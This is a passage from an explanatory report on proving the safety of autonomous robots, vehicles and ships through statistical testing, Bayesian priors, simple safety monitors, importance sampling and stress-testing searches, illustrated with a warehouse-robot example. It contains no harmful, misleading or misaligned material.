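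One remedy is to make the test longer after each failure. The developers could allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first test, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous amount in each later test. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts they make and whether or not the fixes work. The first test requires 3,688 passes, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073, so each failure adds about 690. This penalizes a company whose first fix removed the only fault, because it must still pass the longer test. A reliability-growth model would take the improvement into account, but only by assuming that fixes work.

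Developers may also want to count tests that an earlier release passed. Bishop and colleagues accept this if there is convincing evidence that the change didn't make the system less safe. If the new version is at least as safe as the old one, including the old version's record can only make the estimate too pessimistic. Salako and Zhao describe several proposals for calculating what such a "no worse than before" argument supports. Getting the evidence is harder than doing the calculation. The warehouse developers could probably show that a new battery display doesn't affect braking, but they would have trouble showing that a retrained person detector is no worse in every situation without testing it again.

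### Building confidence through gradual deployment

If testing can't support a claim about a robot's safety over its whole working life, a company can make a smaller claim, put a few robots to work, and use their record to justify deploying more. To calculate how fast the company can expand, Bishop and colleagues work out how likely the next period of operation is to pass without a mishap, given how long the robots have already run without one.

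Suppose the company is 90% sure that its robot has no faults that could ever cause a mishap, and one robot has made 12,000 trips without any. The company can then be about 94% sure that the next 60,000 trips, five times as many, will also be free of mishaps. The calculation assumes that a faulty robot would have the least favourable mishap rate, which is about one every 32,000 trips. A robot with a much higher rate would probably have had a mishap already, and one with a much lower rate would probably complete the next 60,000 trips without one. At the least favourable rate, a robot had a 69% chance of getting through the first 12,000 trips but has only a 16% chance of getting through the next 60,000.

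One robot would take 300 days to make the 60,000 trips, but five would take only 60, so adding robots shortens the time the claim covers. In one of Bishop's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period for which it can be about 95% sure of no mishap drops to 10 months before growing again. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

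A clean record adds less confidence the further ahead the company looks. To be 95% sure that the robot will get through as much operation as it has already seen without failure, the company needs to have been 82% sure at the start that the robot had no such faults. For five times as much operation, it needs to have been 92% sure. For 100 times as much, it needs to have been 95% sure, so the record has added almost nothing.

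Bishop and colleagues think starting beliefs this strong are plausible for simple safety systems on vehicles with limited tasks in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. They don't expect such strong beliefs for self-driving cars on public roads, where their method is useful mainly for short early trials. The method also requires that the vehicle and its use stay the same, and a single mishap removes all the confidence gained. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this kind of calculation to records that include failures. It derives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation consistent with the record and the assessor's stated beliefs, so a company could still make a claim after a mishap, though a weaker one.

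## What prior evidence and an intervening monitor add to test results

Bishop's company could be 94% sure of its robot's next 60,000 trips only because it had been 90% sure, before the first trip, that the robot had no dangerous faults. Evidence from outside the tests, such as a code analysis or the record of similar machines, can support claims that would take far too many clean runs to support by testing alone. A simple monitor that stops the robot in time can support even stronger claims, because developers can analyse it much more thoroughly than they can analyse the robot.

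### How clean runs change a belief

An assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine test results with earlier evidence. They first state their prior, which is how probable they think each value of p is. After the tests, they multiply each of these probabilities by the chance that a robot with that p would have produced the results, then rescale the products so they add up to 100%.

Suppose the assessor thinks the warehouse robot is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 runs or once in 1,000. A robot with the lower failure rate has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 runs in a row, and one with the higher rate has a 5% chance. Multiplying each by the 50% prior probability gives 37% and 2.5%, and 37% is about 94% of their sum. After 2,995 clean runs, the assessor can therefore be about 94% sure that the robot has the lower failure rate.

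The 94% depends on the prior as well as on the tests. An assessor who started 10% sure that the robot was the better one would be 62% sure after the same runs, and one who started 90% sure would be 99% sure.

### What a uniform prior assumes

An assessor with no earlier evidence might treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Averaged over all these values, the chance of n clean runs in a row is 1/(n + 1). After k clean runs, the chance of m more is the chance of k + m clean runs divided by the chance of k:

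(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

Littlewood and Wright used this prior for their stopping rules. Salako and Muhammad take one of their tests, which requires 4,602 clean runs, and list the first three of these claims that it supports. The other two follow from the formula:

| Further runs | Chance that all are clean, after 4,602 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 46 | 99% |
| 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 4,602 | 50% |
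| 46,020 | 9% |

After k clean runs, the chance that the next k will also be clean is about 50%, whatever k is. A company that has tested its robot for a month without a failure can therefore put the chance of another month without one at about 50%.

The uniform prior makes strong assumptions, even though it looks neutral. It gives a 50% chance that the robot fails in more than half of its runs, but few companies would test such a robot. It gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that p is below 1 in 1,000, and no chance that the robot never fails.

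Yet the uniform prior requires almost the same number of clean runs as the zero-failure formula. An assessor who starts with this prior needs 2,994 clean runs to be 95% sure that p is at most 1 in 1,000, and the formula requires 2,995. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the two methods always differ by one run. Anyone who reads 95% confidence after a clean test as a 95% probability is therefore, in effect, assuming a uniform prior.

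### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Most assessors could not justify a probability for every possible value of p, but they might be able to justify one or two claims about it, such as an 80% chance, based on similar projects, that p is below 1 in 1,000. Many priors are consistent with such a claim, and conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever of them leads to the least favourable conclusion. The earlier calculations about streaks and gradual deployment used this method.

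Salako and Muhammad's comparison shows how many more clean runs this caution requires. They keep only two probabilities from the uniform prior: a 1 in 1 million chance that p is below 1 in 1 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is below 1 in 10,000. An assessor who can defend only those two needs 46,861 clean runs to be 99% sure of 46 more, compared with 4,602 under the full uniform prior. The same assessor needs 51,882 clean runs to be 82% sure of 1,000 more.

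The number is so large because, under the worst prior for the 46-run claim, a robot outside those two ranges fails about once in 4,200 runs. That robot has about a one in three chance of passing 4,602 runs. The uniform prior gives most of the probability to robots that would have failed much sooner, so a few thousand passes are enough to rule them out.

A single failure can make some claims impossible to support. Suppose the assessor can defend some chance that p, the probability of failure per run, is below 1 in 1,000, but can't say how far below it is likely to be. After one failure, the method never gives more than a 37% probability that the next 1,000 runs will all pass, however many passes follow the failure. This is because the assessor can't rule out that p is exactly 1 in 1,000, and a robot with that p has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 runs.

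The most pessimistic prior also depends on the claim. A prior that gives the lowest chance of 1,000 more clean runs may not give the lowest probability that p is within its limit, so an assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for every claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that naive attempts to be conservative can produce conclusions that are too optimistic.

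### A robot that may have no faults

The uniform prior rules out perfection, but for a simple machine an assessor may have good reason to think that there are no faults to find. Suppose they are 50% sure that the robot can never break its rule, and have no idea how often it fails if it can. Let q be the chance that a faulty robot passes k runs in a row. Its chance of passing 2k runs is then q², so after k clean runs the probability of k more is

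(0.5 + 0.5q²) / (0.5 + 0.5q)

As with gradual deployment, the worst case is between the extremes, at q = 0.41, where the formula gives 0.83. After k clean runs, the assessor can therefore be at least 83% sure that the next k will also be clean, however often a faulty robot would fail. If they were 90% sure at the start, this minimum rises to 97%.

| Belief before the tests | k more clean runs | 10k more clean runs |
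|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 50% | 9% |
| 50% chance of no faults | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% chance of no faults | at least 97% | at least 93% |

The percentages are the same whether k is 100 or 10,000. More testing lengthens the future period that they cover.

Passing every test doesn't necessarily make an assessor more confident that the robot is perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) argue that in the worst case even an infinite number of passes wouldn't increase that confidence, because a program with an extremely small failure probability would pass too. They therefore suggest claiming "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability so small that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime.

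How small the failure probability must be depends on how often the system has to work. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, may have to act about twice a year for 50 years. If its failure probability is 1 in 10,000 each time, it has a 99% chance of working all 100 times. The warehouse robot makes 730,000 trips in ten years, so for the same 99% chance, its failure probability would have to be about 1 in 73 million per trip.

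### Strong conclusions need strong priors

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini raised the main objection to this use of prior evidence in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993). A feasible amount of testing can give an assessor very high confidence in a very low failure rate only if the assessor was nearly that confident beforehand. The tests then add little, and the assessor has to justify the initial confidence in some other way.

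The objection is correct as a piece of arithmetic, and a simple case shows how it works. Suppose the warehouse developers aimed for a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, but only need to show that it is within 1 in 1,000. The assessor states how sure they are that the developers met their goal. In the worst case, a robot that met the goal only just did so, and a robot that missed it is just over the limit. To be 95% sure that p is within 1 in 1,000, the assessor needs this many clean runs:

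| Sure beforehand that the goal was met | Clean runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The figure 3,270 also appeared in Wald's test, which compares the same two robots. An assessor who begins 95% sure needs no tests, because they already believe what the tests were supposed to show. If they begin 90% sure, 830 runs are enough, but most of the support comes from their initial confidence.

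One reply is that assessors can check some priors. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. The assessor should lower that figure somewhat for doubts about the data, and can raise it again if the new system runs in simulation without a failure. This is sensible, but it takes a long record. By the zero-failure formula, supporting a 99% chance that a system is free of faults would take 299 comparable systems with no known faults.

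Another reply is that many machines have modest targets. The 830 runs in the table are for a limit of 1 in 1,000, which might suit a vehicle on a farm or in a factory. Evidence could plausibly make an assessor 90% sure that such a machine meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. A third reply is to develop the strong belief about a small component instead of the whole robot, as the monitors discussed below are meant to allow.

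### Self-driving cars with a strong prior

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question of how far self-driving cars must drive without a death to show they are as safe as human drivers. The zero-failure formula had given 275 million miles. Zhao's team assumed the manufacturer was aiming for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the manufacturer succeeded needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

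The requirement falls to 69 million miles only for someone who can justify the 90% prior belief. Zhao's team write that it "remains an unsolved problem" how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars. Their best suggestion is a safety system, separate from the car's machine-learning software, that is simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

The prior also limits what the assessor can claim. If they have evidence only that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, no number of clean miles will support a claim that the cars are 200 times safer. The assessor can support a claim slightly weaker than the goal, but only with many clean runs. For the warehouse robot, with a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a 90% prior, showing that p is at most 1 in 9,000 takes about 67,000 clean runs, while the zero-failure formula requires about 27,000.

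After one death, the strong prior makes it harder to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. By the formula in the 2019 paper, an assessor who starts 90% sure that the cars meet their goal then needs about 1.56 billion miles in total, while a standard test that allows for one death needs about 435 million. The worst case is now that meeting the goal would have made a death almost impossible, in which case the death is strong evidence that the cars didn't meet it.

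A company may also want to count its clean miles as evidence for a new city or a new version of the software. The 2020 paper treats both cases the same way. The assessor states how sure they are that the second situation is no more dangerous than the first. If they are 80% sure, more clean miles in the first city at first reduce the number needed in the second, but beyond a certain point they increase it. A very long clean record suggests that the first city is extraordinarily safe for this car, and the safer it is, the easier it is for the second city to be more dangerous. If they are 99% sure, the second city needs no test miles when the record from the first falls within a certain range.

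### A monitor that may be perfect

The strong belief is easier to justify for a small system. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults, and its target was at most one failure in every 1,000 times it had to act. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. The difficulty of assessing this pair prompted *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012), which also covers a complex controller watched by a simple monitor.

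They call the simple part "possibly perfect", meaning that it has a real chance of never failing, however long it is in use. Perfection here concerns its design, since they leave out hardware breakdowns. Suppose the warehouse robot has such an intervening monitor. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The robot breaks its rule in a run only if the main controller would have broken it and the monitor doesn't prevent this.
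2. A perfect monitor always prevents it, so the robot can break the rule only if the monitor is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows which violations an imperfect monitor would miss, so assume that it misses all of them.
4. The chance of a failure is then at most the chance that the main controller fails in this run and the monitor is imperfect.
5. Whether the monitor is perfect was settled when its developers built it, so if the two probabilities are known, the outcome of one run with the main controller has no bearing on it. The two probabilities can be multiplied.

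As a formula, the chance that the whole robot fails in a run is

p(robot) ≤ p(main controller fails) × p(monitor is not perfect)

If the main controller fails once in 1,000 runs and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the robot's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. To show that directly at 95% confidence, the robot would have to pass about 300,000 runs in a row, which would take about four years at 200 runs a day. Showing that the main controller fails at most once in 1,000 runs, with the monitor only observing, takes 15 days.

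The figure of 1 in 100 for the chance that the monitor is imperfect comes from analysis and judgement. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for carefully verified software, though they admit that in 2012 nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. The bound is still open to the objection about strong priors, but it replaces an extreme belief, that a complicated robot fails less than once in 100,000 runs, with a much more moderate one about a small program. If a test or analysis finds a fault in the monitor, that disproves the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole monitor instead of repairing it.

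The bound also helps when developers retrain the main controller. They have to measure its failure probability again, but a perfect monitor stays perfect whatever the controller does. A monitor's measured failure rate might no longer apply, because the new controller may create different dangerous situations that the monitor handles less well.

### Why two failure rates can't be multiplied

If the main controller and an ordinary monitor each fail in 1 run in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail in the same run. This assumes that their failures are independent, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs showed that a figure calculated this way can be far too low.

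Suppose that 99% of runs are easy and neither component ever fails in them. In the other 1%, low sun shines along the aisle, and each component fails one time in ten. Each component therefore fails in 1 run in 1,000 overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000. But even if their failures in the sunny runs are independent, both fail in 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of runs, which is 1 in 10,000, or 100 times more often. To correct the estimate, the assessor would have to know how strongly the difficulty of a run for one component correlates with its difficulty for the other, which is very hard to measure.

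Perfection avoids the problem because it doesn't vary from run to run. A perfect monitor handles sunny runs as reliably as easy ones. An imperfect monitor might fail in exactly the runs in which the main controller fails, but step 3 already assumes that it does. Zhao and colleagues compare the main controller's failure and the monitor's imperfection to black balls drawn from two separate urns, where one draw doesn't influence the other. The first urn holds every situation the system could meet, and a black ball is one in which the main controller fails. The second holds every program that a similar team could have written for the monitor, and a black ball is an imperfect one.

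### Averages, confidence limits and shared doubts

The bound multiplies two known probabilities, but in practice an assessor has only beliefs about them. Littlewood and Rushby show that if those beliefs are independent, the assessor should multiply the average values of the two probabilities. An average can be much higher than the 95% limit from a clean test. An assessor who is 95% sure that the main controller fails less than once in 1,000 runs, and knows nothing more, has to allow for a 5% chance that it always fails. The average could then be as high as 5%, about 50 times the limit.

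With a fuller prior, the average failure probability may be well below the limit. Under a uniform prior, 998 clean runs bring the average down to 1 in 1,000. Testing alone would take about 100,000 clean runs to show an average of 1 in 100,000 for the whole robot, so the monitor still reduces the testing by a factor of about 100.

An assessor who has only upper limits on the probabilities can use a rule from Littlewood and Povyakalo, which Littlewood and Rushby quote as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the main controller's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, and 95% sure that the probability that the monitor is imperfect is below 1 in 100. The assessor can then be 90% sure that the robot's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000. The rule works even if the two beliefs depend on each other, but it puts no limit on the robot's failure probability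 in the remaining 10% of cases.

Beliefs often do depend on each other. If the main controller fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the problem, and the same developers may have written the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one extra term, C, and assume that if there is a shared fault, the system always fails:

p(robot) ≤ C + p(main controller fails) × p(monitor is not perfect)

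They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. With the figures above, this doubles the total to 1 in 50,000. C also limits how far better components can reduce the total. If the main controller's failure probability and the monitor's chance of imperfection both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000.

### What a correct specification gives the monitor

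Littlewood and Rushby's derivation assumes that the monitor's specification is correct. Under that assumption, a proof that the monitor's code matches its specification is direct evidence that the code is perfect, but the proof is worth little if the specification is wrong. Tools can automatically generate a provably correct monitor from a formal specification. For a short formula like the warehouse rule, this might leave very little doubt about the logic.

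But the monitor that has to be perfect includes everything between the sensors and the brakes. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying to London stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault had kept the fuel computers' commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device checked for low fuel, but another computer was programmed to ignore its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed, and by its criteria they hadn't. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. A monitor for the warehouse robot would be just as useless if another program could ignore its command to brake.

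When the monitor and the main controller share a sensor, the calculation needs a separate term for that sensor's failures. Suppose that a tenth of the main controller's failures, or 1 run in 10,000, happen because the scanner misses someone, and that the monitor uses the same scanner. The monitor can't catch these failures. It misses 1 in 100 of the rest, which adds only 9 failures per million runs. The robot's failure probability is then about 1 in 9,200 instead of 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the scanner. Giving the monitor its own scanner would help far more than another proof about its code.

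The specification also doesn't determine when the monitor has to act. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s and a person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The brakes need 0.375 seconds to slow the robot to 0.25 m/s, during which the person covers 0.60 m and the robot 0.23 m. If the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react, they get another 0.26 m closer. The monitor therefore has to command braking when the person is still 2.59 m away. On a dusty floor that halves the robot's deceleration, it has to do so at 3.43 m. A monitor designed for the clean floor would then be imperfect, even though its specification and code were both right.

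A monitor cannot always act in time. If a robot is moving at full speed and someone steps out from behind a shelf 1 m away, the robot breaks its rule before the monitor can react. To prevent every violation, the monitor would have to slow the robot at every blind corner, whether or not anyone is there.

### Switching to a safe controller

A monitor also needs a safe action to trigger. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) presents a framework for building robots that can switch from an unverified main controller to a certified safe controller, much as the F-16's system did. A decision module makes the switch and returns control to the main controller when the danger has passed, so the robot doesn't stay in its slow, cautious mode.

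In one simulation, a drone visited a series of points in a walled square, using a route planner that didn't know about the walls. Before each step, the decision module checked whether the next points on the route were too close to a wall. If so, the safe controller flew the drone back to the middle of the square. The programmer could choose how many points ahead to check, and checking further ahead kept the drone further from the walls.

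In another simulation, two wheeled robots drove to random points on a grid, and each type of danger required a different safe action:

| Danger | Safe action |
|---|---|
| Both robots are heading for the same point | One waits until the other has finished |
| The robot would leave the permitted area | It skips to its next destination |
| The battery is too low for the next steps | It drives to its charging station |

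These actions can conflict, since a robot that is waiting for the other one isn't driving to its charger. The programmers had to work out the priorities by hand, and they put avoiding collisions first and charging the battery last. The simulations show that the switching works, but they don't measure how often it fails.

A stopped warehouse robot always satisfies a speed limit, but it may not be in a safe state, and a correct specification has to cover every unsafe event. If the robot could block a fire exit, for example, the specification would also need a rule against stopping there, and the monitor could no longer satisfy the specification by braking wherever the robot was. Littlewood and Rushby make a similar point about aircraft, where shutting down a faulty system may be dangerous unless another system can take over its work.

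### The cost of needless stops

An intervening monitor introduces a new kind of failure, because it can act when there was no danger. The main controller's reliability does nothing to limit these errors, since the monitor makes them alone. In Littlewood and Rushby's analysis, the rate of needless actions is at most

(rate of needless actions if the monitor is imperfect) × p(monitor is imperfect in this respect)

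plus a term for shared parts such as sensors. They calculate that a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection is a great help against missed dangers, because it multiplies a failure rate that is already low. Against needless actions, the monitor might need a chance of imperfection as low as 1 in a million if those actions are costly. Testing can ease this requirement. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would act needlessly only very rarely, 1 in 1,000 may be enough here too.

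A monitor's needless intervention can be worse than the fault it was meant to prevent. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The plane was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, which the designers of a monitor had considered impossible. The monitor was designed to treat such a reading as a sign of a faulty data connection, so it reset the connection. It met its specification, but the specification was a poor test for a faulty connection. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor of this kind was probably the wrong design for that system.

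With a correct specification, the warehouse monitor can't make that mistake, but it will still brake for people who would have turned aside before they came within 1.5 m. If it does this once in 100 trips, the robot will slow down needlessly twice a day. Each slowdown delays the robot by only a few seconds, so the developers can set the braking distance for the dusty floor.

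## How targeted tests reduce the number of runs, and what they can miss

Prior evidence and an intervening monitor reduce the number of test runs needed by adding evidence from outside the tests. Developers can also learn more from each run by choosing its situation well. Most runs drawn at random from the operating mix are uninformative because the warehouse aisle is empty in 70% of them. Developers who test dangerous situations more often than these occur in real use will see failures much sooner, but they can no longer use the share of failed tests as an estimate of the failure probability p.

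### The cost of random sampling

Suppose the robot's true p is 1 in a million and the developers want to estimate it to within 10%. Here that means a standard error, the typical size of the random error, of a tenth of p. Since a count varies by about its square root, they need to see about 100 failures, give or take 10. At one failure per million runs, that takes about 100 million runs. For any relative error r, the number is

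n ≈ 1 / (p × r²)

At one simulated run per second, 100 million runs take just over three years. In the warehouse, at 200 trips a day, they would take almost 1,400 years.

*Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) notes that the number of runs needed to estimate a failure probability p grows in proportion to 1/p. Much smaller samples usually contain no failures, so they give an estimate of zero. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) repeated random sampling 30 times at each of several sample sizes, with a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10^-5. Most of the smaller samples gave an estimate of exactly zero. The zero-failure formula avoids this mistake because it gives an upper limit on the failure probability, about 3/n for n runs without a failure, instead of an estimate.

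### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, developers choose how often to test each situation, then correct for that choice by weighting each result. The weight is the situation's share of real trips divided by its share of the tests. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the average of the weighted results estimates p.

In the operating mix described earlier, the robot fails once in 100,000 trips when a person is in plain view and once in 1,000 when someone steps out from behind a shelf. The developers don't know these rates, but they suspect that people stepping out are the main danger, so they choose the following shares:

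| Situation | Share of real trips | Share of test runs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | 70% | 0% | – |
| Person in plain view | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Person steps out | 5% | 80% | 0.0625 |

In 100,000 test runs, the developers can expect 80 failures with people stepping out and 0.2 with people in plain view. The weighted total is 80 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 5.25, and dividing by 100,000 gives 1 in 19,000, which is the true p. The standard error is about 15% of p. Random sampling would need about 840,000 runs to reach the same standard error, so targeting cuts the number of runs by about seven-eighths.

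Testers can leave out the empty aisle because the robot can't break its rule there. They still need some runs with people in plain view, although those runs will probably all pass. If one did fail, it would count 20 times as much as a failure in a run where someone steps out.

More precise targeting saves far more runs. Suppose the robot fails only when someone steps out while it is carrying a very heavy bin across a dusty patch of floor. This situation arises in 1 trip in 100,000, and the robot fails in one in ten of those trips, so p is 1 in a million. If the developers know that the robot fails only in this situation, and how often the situation arises, they can test only that situation. In 900 runs they will see about 90 failures, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and their estimate of p will have a standard error of 10%. Random sampling would take 100 million runs to reach the same standard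 error.

### Failures in a region nobody sampled

Those 900 runs are enough only if the developers are right about where the failures are. Suppose the robot also fails when low sun shines into its camera and hides a person, which raises the true failure probability p from 1 in a million to 10 in a million. If the developers still test only heavy bins on dusty floors, they will estimate p at 1 in a million with a standard error of 10%, an estimate that looks precise but is ten times too low.

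After 90,000 runs of the same kind, the standard error is down to 1%, but the estimate is still ten times too low. The test results don't show the problem because the standard error measures only the variation among runs with heavy bins.

As a precaution, developers can draw some of the runs from the ordinary operating mix. If half of the 900 runs come from the mix, no run can have a weight above 2, and the estimate is correct on average. But 450 ordinary runs have only about a 0.4% chance of including a failure caused by low sun. Developers who see no such failure will still put p at about 1 in a million, while a single one, with a weight of about 2, will raise the estimate to about 0.2%, which is over 200 times too high.

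### DNV's method of finding, targeting and certifying

The assurance company DNV recommends this kind of mixture as part of a three-stage method. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains it for a general audience. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) give the mathematics in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They start with a set of conditions that are safe according to a simplified model, then use a more detailed simulator to find out how often the system fails in them.

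In the first stage, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts which untested conditions will lead to failure and how uncertain each prediction is. The testers mostly choose uncertain conditions near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe, with some random choices so that they don't keep testing one place. In the second stage, they draw a share of the runs from the region where failures seem likely and the rest from normal operation. In the third, they weight the results and calculate an upper limit on p:

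limit = average + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here N is the number of runs, V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and β is the accepted chance of error, such as 0.05.

Dietrich's team tried this on a simulated car that has to brake behind another. The car could brake at 8 m/s² in the simplified model but only at 3 m/s² in the detailed one, so some supposedly safe combinations of speed and distance led to a crash. Ten times as many runs shrank the gap between the calculated limit and the true failure probability almost tenfold, compared with about threefold for ordinary random sampling. DNV also reports tighter limits for a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. In the car example, the team treated all starting conditions in the set as equally likely, which they wouldn't be in real traffic.

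The formula also shows that even well-targeted tests need a minimum number of runs. If half the runs come from the operating mix, W is 2, and at 95% confidence the last term alone is about 17/N. For the 900 runs with heavy bins, the limit is therefore at least 1.9%. This limit is correct, unlike the estimate of 1 in a million, but it's about 1,900 times the true p. To get the limit down to 1 in 1,000, the developers would need more than 17,000 runs, however well they targeted them. They could support the same claim with 2,995 ordinary runs if none failed.

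The method is therefore most useful when a system fails occasionally in ordinary testing and the developers want a limit close to the true failure rate. Targeted tests alone can't show that a robot almost never fails, because the limit has to allow for failures outside the targeted region. To rule those out, the developers need either many ordinary runs or an analysis showing that the robot can't fail there. DNV adds that any such limit depends on a realistic simulator and the right mix of operating conditions.

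### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Developers can use splitting without knowing in advance which situations are dangerous, as long as they can measure how close a run has come to failing, for example with the monitor's signed score. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a version called subset simulation, which replaces one rare event with a chain of nested events. Each is fairly likely once the one before it has happened, and the last one is the failure itself.

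For the warehouse robot, it could work like this:

1. The developers do 1,000 simulated runs and pick out the 100 that came closest to breaking the rule. The best score among these 100 becomes the first threshold.
2. For each of the 100 runs, they go back to the moment when its score crossed the threshold. They start ten new runs from there with different random events, such as the person's next step.
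3. They pick out the closest 100 of these 1,000 new runs, set a stricter threshold, and repeat.
4. If a tenth of the runs in the sixth round break the rule, p is about 1/10 multiplied by itself six times, or 1 in a million.

The six rounds take 6,000 runs. If all the runs in a round were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of p, and about 32,000 runs would reduce it to 10%. The number actually needed is higher, because ten runs that start from the same moment share the same history and so are not independent. The method can still take thousands of times fewer runs than the 100 million needed for random sampling. If nothing in the simulation is random after the start, the developers can instead make small changes to the starting conditions of the closest runs.

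Splitting works only if the score gets worse gradually on the way to a failure. The score doesn't worsen before the sensor counter overflows at 11 minutes, so the runs closest to that failure look no worse than the others. Splitting can also miss a whole region. A robot with a heavy bin on a dusty floor brakes slowly in many runs and often comes close to breaking its rule, whereas low sun doesn't affect the score until the camera misses someone. The 100 closest runs may therefore all involve heavy bins, in which case splitting will give the same estimate as before, which is ten times too low.

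### Searching for failures

Developers who want to fix faults don't need to know the probability of failure, p. In falsification, they search for any run that breaks the specification. In adaptive stress testing, a form of falsification, a second program learns by trial and error to make the robot fail. The program gets a higher reward for using more likely disturbances, so it should find failures that could plausibly happen.

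Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used this method on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the second program adds errors to the truck's estimate of where the car is. It pays a penalty for every unlikely error and a large one if there is no collision, which is larger still if the truck never came close to the car. The team also trained a diffusion model, the type of program used to generate images, to produce dangerous sequences of errors. They compared both with errors drawn at random:

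| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | 14 hours |
| Diffusion model | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | 17 hours |

Both searches found collisions in much less time than random testing had run without finding any. These times exclude tuning the adaptive stress testing, for which the team tried 15 combinations of settings with 300 runs each. The planner was hard to make crash. By comparison, a simple driver model often used in research had crashed in 40.1% of runs with random errors.

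The 94.6% measures how well the second program had learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck crashes. Its errors were much less likely to occur than the diffusion model's, and its collisions tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion model caused fewer but more varied collisions. In four of its nine collisions, the truck couldn't have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and Warner's team blamed the planner for the other five. The random errors represented the worst sensor that a safety requirement would allow and weren't measured from a real one, so even a good estimate of the collision rate would describe a truck with that worst-case sensor.

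If the monitor is right, one failure proves that the simulated system can break its rule, but a search that finds no failure proves much less. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 96% of runs with one value for how fast the program learned, but in only 3% with two other values, although the truck and the traffic were the same. A team that had chosen one of those two values might have thought the planner was much safer.

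*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence of this. The researchers trained a program to steer two ships so that a third, which had a collision-avoidance system, would hit one of them. It succeeded in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When they changed the avoidance system to turn left instead of right, the same program succeeded in only 19. After further training against both versions, it succeeded in 55% of situations with either. The drop to 19 therefore came largely from the program's lack of practice against the new version, so it didn't show that turning left was much safer.

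Sitorus and colleagues write that in safety validation, a system is considered safe if a finite search finds no failure, or if its estimated failure probability is low enough. Their own results are a good argument against relying on an unsuccessful search. In one traffic situation, two of their three learning methods found a collision and the other found none. In another, the only method to find a collision was the one that had found the fewest overall. All three methods failed in some situations, which the team attributes to ship positions and speeds that made a collision impossible. That explanation relies on geometry, because the failed searches alone couldn't show whether a situation was safe or a collision was just hard to find.

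Developers can't infer anything about p from an unsuccessful search unless they know how likely the search is to find a fault that exists. Suppose they are 50% sure that the robot has a certain type of fault, and that the search finds such faults 70% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the fault exists falls to 0.15/0.65, or 23%. They could measure the 70% by planting faults in copies of the robot's software, but they would have to assume that real faults are no harder to find than planted ones. Even then, the 23% is the probability that the fault exists, not the rate at which the robot fails.

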